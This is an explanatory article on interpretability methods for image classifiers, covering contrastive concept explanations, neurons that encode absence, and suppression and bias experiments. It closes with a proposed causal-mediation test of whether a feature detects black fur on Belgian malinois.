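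Visser and colleagues apply the subtraction to concepts, extracted as directions in the penultimate layer. One of their ten beagle concepts strongly favours the English foxhound over the beagle, which an explanation of the beagle score alone wouldn't reveal. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts that mattered most to the margin changed it more than removing two random ones. The separation is incomplete for similar breeds. Changing the two concepts that best separate beagles from foxhounds also noticeably changed the network's preference for dogs over everything else.

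### Grass, people and the Alaskan malamute

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) searches for the components that separate a chosen pair of classes. Herdt and Otero Baguer build on a method for explaining a single class. They take up to 60 photographs that the network assigns to the class and record a hidden layer's activations at every position. They multiply the activations at each position by that position's contribution to the class score and drop positions that count against the class. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to break the result into six components, each a pattern of neuron activity without negative values. To show what a component stands for, they find the crops of real photographs whose activations are most similar to it.

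As a test, Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked the best crop for each of the six components into one image and gave it to the network. For the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, the network predicted the intended class for 94.1 percent of the thousand ImageNet classes. Many of the crops came from photographs of the intended class, which could explain the result, so they repeated the test with crops taken only from photographs that the network assigned to other classes. The network still predicted the intended class for 71 percent of the classes. The crops for "basketball" came from photographs that the network had labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

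The result shows that the six components together are often enough to produce a class, but not that each one is necessary. The rate also depends on the layer and the network. It fell to 30 percent with components from an earlier layer, and for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it was 42.9 percent even at the last layer.

It also does little to tell similar classes apart. For the Alaskan malamute, the adversarially trained network gave the stacked crops a probability of only 0.14 for "malamute", against 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian husky". The noses, eyes and ears in the malamute crops looked much like those in the husky crops. Herdt and Otero Baguer conclude that they had explained a more generic dog.

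To contrast the two breeds, they keep only positions that contribute at least a quarter as much as the strongest position in the same photograph. They train a small linear classifier to tell the malamute positions from the husky positions, using the activations x at each one:

z = w · x + b

A positive z means the position looks more like a malamute. The method then multiplies the activations at every position by z, or by zero if z is negative, and extracts six components as before. This removes positions typical of huskies and gives the most weight to those most typical of malamutes. Crops chosen this way raised the probability of "malamute" from 0.14 to 0.50.

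Only one of the new malamute components showed a dog's head. Three others showed a dog's feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads. Grass and people aren't features of the breed, so the network had apparently learned something about the circumstances in which people photograph the two breeds.

Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the human component by pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies. As a control, they pasted a black area in the same place.

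| Photographs | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person pasted in | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black area pasted in | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Covering part of the photograph explains about a third of the husky's loss and none of the malamute's gain. The rest must come from what the pasted crop showed. However, the test used one person, cropped from a photograph the network had classified as a malamute, so the crop may have carried other traces of that class. There was no similar test for grass.

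They also checked the direction the linear classifier finds. They took photographs of one class, moved the hidden activations towards another class by ten different amounts, and kept the best result. The prediction switched to the intended class for about 80 percent of class pairs in the adversarially trained network, but for 34 percent in the standard ResNet-50. They drew the pairs at random, so few can have been as similar as the malinois and the German shepherd.

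The malamute components come from photographs that the network classifies as malamutes, so they can show only what is in those photographs. Features that malamutes lack can appear only in the opposite comparison, where one of the husky components showed larger eyes. Even then, we can't tell whether large eyes raise the husky score, lower the malamute score or do both. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats presence and absence alike, defining a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when they are added or removed. But the time needed to check the possible sets grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

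### How a neuron can encode an absence

In *What is Missing?*, Robin Hesse and four co-authors study absence inside the network. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

f(x, concept present) < f(x, concept absent)

Here f is the activation and x is the rest of the image, which has to stay the same. The definition is lenient, because it counts any drop in activation, however small. It is also impossible to keep x exactly the same in a photograph. Adding a black saddle to a dog, for example, covers the original fur, and the neuron may have been responding to that fur.

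A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation. Without that source, it would be at zero whether or not the concept was present. The source can be another concept, the average activity of the previous layer or a constant bias.

Hesse's team demonstrates this with a model of motion detection in the fruit fly. Some of the fly's neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator seems to expand, which produces motion in several directions at once, so these neurons can distinguish it from something that is merely moving right. The team built a small network by hand that receives two successive video frames. Its first layer measures motion in each direction, and its two outputs are

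output 1 = rightward − leftward

output 2 = 0.5 × rightward + 0.5 × leftward

If each motion has strength 1, output 1 equals 1 for rightward motion alone and 0 when both motions are present. The team then used two standard methods, mapping which pixels contribute to each output and searching for the input patch that activates it most. Both methods described output 2 reasonably well. For output 1, both methods showed only rightward motion, as they would have for a detector that ignored leftward motion.

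The example shows that standard methods can miss an absence, but it does not show that networks learn to encode one, because the team set those weights by hand. A second network did learn to encode an absence, after training on images of scattered red and blue pixels where half the images also contained one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. The output for "green pixel" learned to be suppressed by red and blue, which shows that a concept can suppress a neuron even when it gives no information about the class.

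### Looking for what suppresses a feature

An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributes to a score. On a photograph of a malinois, it can't mark the black saddle of a German shepherd, because the photograph has no saddle pixels. Hesse's team therefore also computes a class's attributions on images of other classes. If a black saddle lowers the malinois score, the malinois attribution should be negative on the saddle in a photograph of a German shepherd.

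Doing this for every class and every photograph in ImageNet would take a lot of computation. As a shortcut, the team took each penultimate channel of a ResNet-50 and computed attributions only on the ten photographs containing the patches that activated it least. The average negative attribution was 178, against 112 for random photographs. Some of the 112 may come from suppressing concepts in the random photographs, but the method is also noisy, so a negative region in a single map is weak evidence.

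Attributions for a single class score also have the flaw that Setpal and Liu describe. Suppose a saddle feature has a weight of −0.5 for the malinois and 0.5 for the German shepherd, so the saddle lowers the malinois logit. If we add 0.5 to this feature's weight for every class, the weights become 0 and 1, and the saddle no longer lowers the malinois logit, but every probability stays the same. Whether a class score encodes the absence of a saddle can therefore depend on a constant that has no effect on predictions, an ambiguity that neurons inside the network don't have. Subtracting the German shepherd's attributions from the malinois's removes the constant.

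For those neurons, the team turns activation maximisation around and looks for the input that makes the activation as low as possible:

x* = argmin over x of z(x)

It matters that z is the activation before ReLU, because after ReLU an image that strongly suppresses the neuron and one that merely fails to activate it would both give zero. The image that minimises z can be computed, but for ImageNet networks the team searched real photographs for the patches with the lowest activation. Olah and colleagues had already computed minimising images in 2017, though to show a neuron's range rather than to find absences.

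Other findings also give reasons to look beyond the strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in brains, where many neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and mice respond to one set of features and are suppressed by another.

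### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

To measure suppression in trained classifiers, Hesse's team took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel of the last layer before the class scores. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all channels for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

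| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the average activation by about a tenth, while a least-activating patch removed most of the activation. The two kinds of patch had reliably different effects in 2,036 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, all 512 channels of VGG19, and 615 of the transformer's 768 neurons.

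These counts are less surprising than they look, because a reliable difference can be small and the team had searched a whole dataset for patches with low activations. The experiment does show that the patches still suppressed a channel when something else in the photograph was activating it. The ResNet-50 measurements come from just before the network adds the previous block's output and applies ReLU, so the effect on the final penultimate feature could be larger or smaller.

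The team next tested whether suppression changes predictions. For every validation photograph that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important penultimate channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the border. This changed 84 percent of predictions, while random patches changed 8 percent. But a patch that suppresses a border collie channel may show another dog, and the network may be recognising that dog. When the team allowed the patches to lower activations but not to raise any, the rate fell to 8.2 percent, against 3.5 percent for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore depended on activations that the patches raised. The 4.7-point difference from random patches is evidence that suppression matters by itself. It probably understates the effect, since the team chose the patches to suppress only one channel.

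There is less evidence about dog breeds. The team illustrates its idea with the Irish setter, which a network might recognise partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout, but reports no measurements for that pair. It does show a real channel that is important for the border collie, and patches of Leonbergers suppress that channel. The ResNet-50 classified one of the least-activating patches as a German shepherd.

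The team reports the same pattern across many channels but shows only three. For each channel, it hand-picked three of eight patches to give a consistent picture. The full set of eight for the border collie channel shows several different concepts, so "no Leonberger" is at best part of what the channel encodes.

### Removing a bias that depends on absence

Attempts to correct a classifier can also fail when people overlook an absence. In a well-known collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured plasters or stickers often appear beside benign lesions, and networks learn to use them. Hesse's team exaggerated this bias by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained networks in three ways and tested them on lesions with the patches in different places. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

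| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99 | 51 | 2 |
| Penalty on the patch's attribution to "benign" | 92 | 77 | 41 |
| Penalty on its attribution to both classes | 89 | 81 | 59 |

Without a correction, the network relied almost entirely on whether the patch was present. The usual correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the benign score. This worked well on lesions without patches, but accuracy on malignant lesions with patches was only 17 percent. The patch no longer counted as strong evidence for "benign", but its absence still counted as evidence for "malignant". Extending the penalty to the malignant score raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches to 43 percent.

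The last network still relied a good deal on the patch, recognising 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch and 43 percent with one. The team considers the bias successfully removed because this network matched the 81 percent of a network trained without patches, but that is true only for lesions without patches. In a vision transformer, the second penalty helped less, raising accuracy with the patches reversed from 56 to 60 percent.

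Similarly, a dog breed classifier trained to ignore black masks when scoring the malinois might still use the lack of a mask as evidence for another fawn breed.

### Black fur in the wrong place

The classic colouring of a German shepherd includes a black saddle, according to the pet-sitting company Rover, whereas large black patches are a fault in a malinois. A classifier could use this difference through a feature such as

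activation = max(0, 1.5 × fawn coat − 2 × black saddle)

The numbers in this example are invented. A photograph of a malinois with a fawn coat of strength 2 and no saddle gives the feature an activation of 3. A photograph of a German shepherd with an equally strong tan coat and a saddle of strength 1.5 gives 3 − 3 = 0, because the saddle cancels the coat's contribution. If the feature's weight is 0.9 for the malinois and −0.1 for the German shepherd, it adds 3 to the malinois's margin over the German shepherd on the first photograph and nothing on the second.

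The feature supports the malinois class by being active on malinois photographs. A black saddle would have prevented that activity. The feature is silent on German shepherds, so there it contributes zero to every class. An image that maximises the feature would show a fawn coat, and so would the photographs that activate it most strongly. They would look the same if the feature ignored saddles, and most people would name it "fawn coat". Setting the feature to zero would show that it affects the margin, but not that it depends on the absence of a saddle. An image that minimises the feature could show the saddle, and so could a map of what lowers the feature on photographs of German shepherds.

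The black-fur hypothesis becomes harder to judge if a black mask also raises the activation. The maximising image would then show black fur on the muzzle, and the minimising image would show it on the back. A groenendael is black in both places, so the two effects could cancel and give an activation near zero. Someone who tested the feature only on groenendaels would then wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to black fur.

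Painting a black saddle on a malinois in a photograph would help test whether black fur suppresses the feature. The fur has to be on the dog's back, so pasting a patch of it into the corner of the photograph, as Hesse's team did with its patches, wouldn't be enough. But the saddle also hides some of the fawn coat, and hiding the coat would lower the activation even if black fur had no effect. A blue blanket covering the same area would hide just as much of the coat, so if the saddle lowers the activation clearly more than the blanket does, the black fur itself is probably suppressing the feature.

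## A combined test of the black-fur hypothesis

Anyone with a trained classifier and a few hundred photographs could test the black-fur hypothesis on a single feature. The test below is a proposal, not a published experiment, although researchers have used most of its steps separately. The activations, weights and margins in the worked examples are invented.

### Deciding what to test

The tester should write down the exact claim before looking at any test photographs. It should specify the network, the layer, the feature's number, what counts as black fur, the relevant rival classes, the predictions of each hypothesis, and the smallest effect that would matter. The definition of black fur needs care because people could disagree about whether the black-tipped hairs of the overlay count. One workable rule is to require a solid black area at least as large as the dog's ear.

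The test photographs must be new, because the photographs that suggested a name can't also confirm it. For this reason, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) check names on newly generated images in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. The photographs that most strongly activated neuron 162, in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They generated images of each and counted how many activated the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary photographs do. The share was 98 percent for curly coats and 26 percent for beards, so "small round beards" was probably the wrong name. Across a ResNet-50, their names averaged 86 percent, against 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. Part of that lead comes from discarding their names that score below average and then recomputing the average.

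Few of the 50 malinois in ImageNet's validation set will lack visible black fur, so the tester would have to collect more photographs of malinois without it. Whoever sorts the photographs into groups shouldn't know how strongly each one activates the feature.

### Four groups of photographs

The photographs show malinois or other breeds, with or without visible black fur, in roughly equal numbers. The table gives the activation that each hypothesis predicts.

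| What the feature detects | Malinois, black fur | Malinois, no black fur | Other breed, black fur | Other breed, no black fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fur on any breed | High | Low | High | Low |
| Black fur on malinois only | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The whole malinois | High | High | Low | Low |
| Black mask on a fawn coat | High | Low | High on pugs, low on groenendaels | Low |
| Working dogs' equipment | High only with equipment | High only with equipment | High only with equipment | High only with equipment |
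| Black fur and something unrelated | High | Low | High | Low, unless the unrelated thing is present |

One can separate the first two hypotheses by comparing how much black fur raises the activation in malinois and in other breeds. Suppose the four averages, from left to right, are 3.0, 0.4, 2.8 and 0.3. Black fur then adds 2.6 in malinois and 2.5 in other breeds, so the feature responds to black fur in general. If the third average were 0.5 instead of 2.8, black fur would add only 0.2 in other breeds, so the feature would respond to black fur mainly in malinois.

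The four groups should match in other respects. A groenendael shows far more black than a malinois, so the third group should include close-ups and breeds with small black areas. Dogs with grey muzzles are better for the second group than malinois facing away, because turning away hides the eyes as well as the mask. Harnesses and grass should appear about equally often in all four groups. A few hundred random ImageNet photographs would help to reveal any unrelated second meaning of the feature, which dog photographs alone could easily miss.

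### Measuring how much of the effect passes through the feature

A feature could match one row of the table perfectly and still have no effect on predictions. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the properties a model detected and those that affected its output. They tested a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates a list of named properties and then predicts the class from that list. The model judged 112 properties of birds with 97.7 percent accuracy. When the researchers set each property to "absent" in turn, properties already labeled absent accounted for 58.4 percent of the total change in output.

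Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of its use on neural networks, traces the central quantities to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain the idea with one of Pearl's examples. A drug for a disease gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug thus has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

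Vig and colleagues applied this to language models. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in phrases such as "The nurse said that" and measured the change in the odds of "he" against "she". They then repeated the replacement while holding a neuron at its original value. The remaining change was the direct effect, which doesn't pass through that neuron.

For the malinois, recolouring the black fur corresponds to the drug, and the feature to the aspirin. Each photograph goes through the classifier three times. The example uses the earlier weights of 0.9 for the malinois, 0.8 for the German shepherd and 0.3 for the kelpie.

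| Run | Feature's activation | Malinois's margin over the kelpie |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Black fur recoloured fawn | 0 | 1.5 |
| Black fur recoloured, feature held at its original value | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Recolouring lowers the margin by 2.5, but only by 0.7 if the feature stays at 3.0. The remaining 1.8 passes through the feature:

share through the feature = (3.3 − 1.5) / (4.0 − 1.5) = 1.8 / 2.5 = 72 percent

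Holding a neuron fixed means overwriting its activation. For an SAE feature, it means multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the amount its activation fell after recolouring, then adding the result to the activations from the recoloured photograph.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) uses an equivalent fraction for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers paint an object out of a photograph, run the model on the edited copy, and restore the original activations of one attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism. A fraction near 1 means that restoring the head recovers almost all of the lost performance, and a negative fraction means that it makes performance worse. Most heads scored close to zero. The researchers kept only objects that the models recognised in the original and missed in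 the edited copy, which is reasonable for locating where recognition happens. In the malinois test, dropping photographs that the model still classifies as malinois after recolouring would exaggerate the effect of black fur, so every successfully recoloured photograph should be kept.

The 72 percent applies only to the kelpie. Against the German shepherd, the drop in the margin that passes through the feature is (0.9 − 0.8) × 3.0 = 0.3, regardless of the total drop.

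A share can also exceed 100 percent. Suppose recolouring makes the dog's eyes stand out, and other features raise the margin over the kelpie by 0.8. The feature still lowers the margin by 1.8, but the margin falls by only 1.0 overall, so the feature's share is 180 percent. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) computes the same kind of ratio for whole layers and treats values outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign of interactions. In the penultimate layer, features do not interact, so such values mean only that some features offset others. Reporting the amounts along with the percentage is safer.

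In earlier layers the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, as Vig and colleagues warn. Suppose the margin is twice the value of the larger of two features, and recolouring lowers both features from 1 to 0, so the margin falls from 2 to 0. Holding the first feature at 1 during recolouring prevents the whole loss, so that feature seems responsible for the entire effect. But setting it to 0 on the original photograph changes nothing, because the second feature is still at 1, and by this calculation the first feature seems to have no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination and considers it common in neural networks. For a feature in an earlier layer, the tester should report both calculations.

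Whether separate effects add up to the joint effect also depends on the scale. Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes in the odds. In the small version of GPT-2, the separate effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but part of the gap may come from the scale. If ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds, their separate effects are 0.65 each, or 6.5 in total, while their joint effect is 147, even without any interaction on the logarithmic scale. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the logarithm of the odds ratio and defines the effects so that they add up. For two named classes, this logarithm is the change in the margin.

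Mediation can also be estimated by statistics alone. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studies three models that answer questions about images. It estimates from variation across images that about 20 percent of the effect of changing an object's colour saturation passes through one measured property of the object. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what else varies with that property. Holding the feature fixed avoids most of those assumptions.

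### Controls

The 1.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) set eight selected channels to zero in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, which lowered accuracy on the channels' preferred class by 38.3 percentage points. Setting eight random channels to zero lowered it by 3.6 points. The random channels matched the selected ones in number but not in activity. Channels chosen for their response to a class are probably more active on it, so setting them to zero is also a larger change.

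For the malinois, the control features should therefore have an average activation of about 3.0 on the same photographs. If they are SAE features, their decoder directions should also have equal lengths. One could draw 200 such features and count how many affect the margin as much as the supposed black-fur feature. A small difference between that feature and the controls would not be surprising, since it is only a single feature. In the experiment by Chouman and colleagues, the gap between selected and random channels was 34.7 points for eight channels but only 11.2 for three.

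The recolouring needs controls, because an image editor can change more than the colour. One control is to recolour an equally large fawn patch on the dog's shoulder. Another is to turn the black fur dark brown, which shows whether the feature depends on black or on any dark fur. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a similar control for location. When they replaced the parts of the input that covered an object, about 8 percent of the total, the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy at naming objects fell from 58.1 to 19.4 percent. Replacing the same number of random parts lowered it only to 56.6 percent.

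Other black-furred breeds should go through the same procedure. If recolouring a groenendael or a schipperke stops the feature from activating and lowers that breed's score, the classifier uses the feature for more breeds than the malinois. Ji and colleagues report this pattern in a ResNet-50, where removing a neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy on feline classes.

A second training run shows whether the result depends on one network's random starting weights. Neuron numbers don't correspond between runs, so the tester must find the most similar feature in the new network by comparing activations on the exploratory photographs, then repeat the test on the new photographs. If there is no counterpart, the claim may still be true, but only of the first network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random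 weights, since SAEs find features that look interpretable even in such networks.

Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. A search through 2,048 features has the same problem. With the usual 5 percent threshold, about 102 of them would seem to respond to black fur even if none did.

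*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) corrects for testing 24,576 SAE features with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24,576, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent, which suits features that someone will interpret one by one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a looser correction that limits the expected share of false findings. It gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label, then keeps the features whose link to the label is clearly stronger than their copy's. With a limit of 10 percent, it kept 129 of 512 features of a language model, so about 13 of them could be false.

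The simplest correction is to choose one feature using the exploratory photographs and test only that feature on the new ones. Its p-value then needs no adjustment for the earlier search. This also saves computation if the p-value comes from comparisons with randomised networks. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05 for one feature. Passing the strictest step of Holm's method for 2,048 features would take at least 40,959 networks.

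### Scoring the picture against the effect

The last measurement tests whether a visualization of the feature helps to predict its effect. Ji and colleagues compare a name with activations, whereas the score proposed here compares a picture with changes in the margin. People who see the visualization, but no activations or class scores, rank the test photographs by how well they match it. The tester then sets the feature to zero on each photograph, records how far the malinois's margin falls, and compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

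ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a photograph's two ranks and n is the number of photographs. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

In the penultimate layer, if the rival class is always the kelpie, removing the feature lowers the margin by 0.6 times its activation, so ranking the photographs by effect is the same as ranking them by activation. The score would then measure only whether the picture predicts activation. It becomes more informative if each photograph's rival is the class that scored highest among the alternatives before the removal. The example has five photographs of malinois.

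| Match with the picture | Activation | Strongest rival | Fall in margin | Rank by fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | German shepherd | 0.40 | 3rd |
| 2nd | 3.0 | Kelpie | 1.80 | 1st |
| 3rd | 2.5 | Kelpie | 1.50 | 2nd |
| 4th | 1.5 | German shepherd | 0.15 | 5th |
| 5th | 0.5 | Kelpie | 0.30 | 4th |

The picture predicts the order of the activations perfectly, but its rank correlation with the effect is only 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The photograph that best matches the picture has a small effect because the feature supports the German shepherd almost as much as the malinois.

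Five photographs are far too few for a real test. With 200, unrelated rankings would typically give scores within about 0.07 of zero. The photographs should all show dogs, since ranking by almost any picture of a dog would put dogs above teapots. Repeating the ranking with pictures of other dog features would also help, because a score of 0.6 means little if those pictures reach 0.55. Ranks ignore the size of the effects, so a feature whose effects were a thousand times smaller would get the same score. The tester should therefore also report the average fall in the margin, which is 0.83 here.

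### Results that would refute each claim

The claim about content fails if malinois without visible black fur activate the feature as strongly as those with it, or if recolouring the black fur lowers the activation no more than recolouring a shoulder does. High activation on pugs and low activation on groenendaels, even in close-ups with matching amounts of black, would refute "black fur" as a name for the feature but would be consistent with "black mask on a fawn coat".

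The feature could be class-specific in what activates it, in which class scores it affects, or in both. It is not specific in the first sense if the same amount of black fur activates it about as strongly on other breeds as on the malinois. It is not specific in the second sense if removing it changes the scores of several other breeds as much as the malinois score. A feature for black fur in general would not be specific in either sense.

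The claim about use fails if, for every similar breed on the list, holding the feature at its original value restores no more of the malinois's margin than holding the control features does. It also fails for a particular breed if the feature raises that breed's score more than the malinois's, as it would with the groenendael weight of 1.0 in the first section. Even if the claim fails for this feature, the classifier may still use black fur through other features, so the total effect of recolouring should be reported separately.

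A result near zero refutes a claim only if the measurement is precise enough. Suppose the tester decided beforehand that an effect below 0.3 on the margin would be too small to matter. An average of 0.1 with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.25 would then count against the claim. The same average with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6 would be inconclusive, and the tester would need more photographs.
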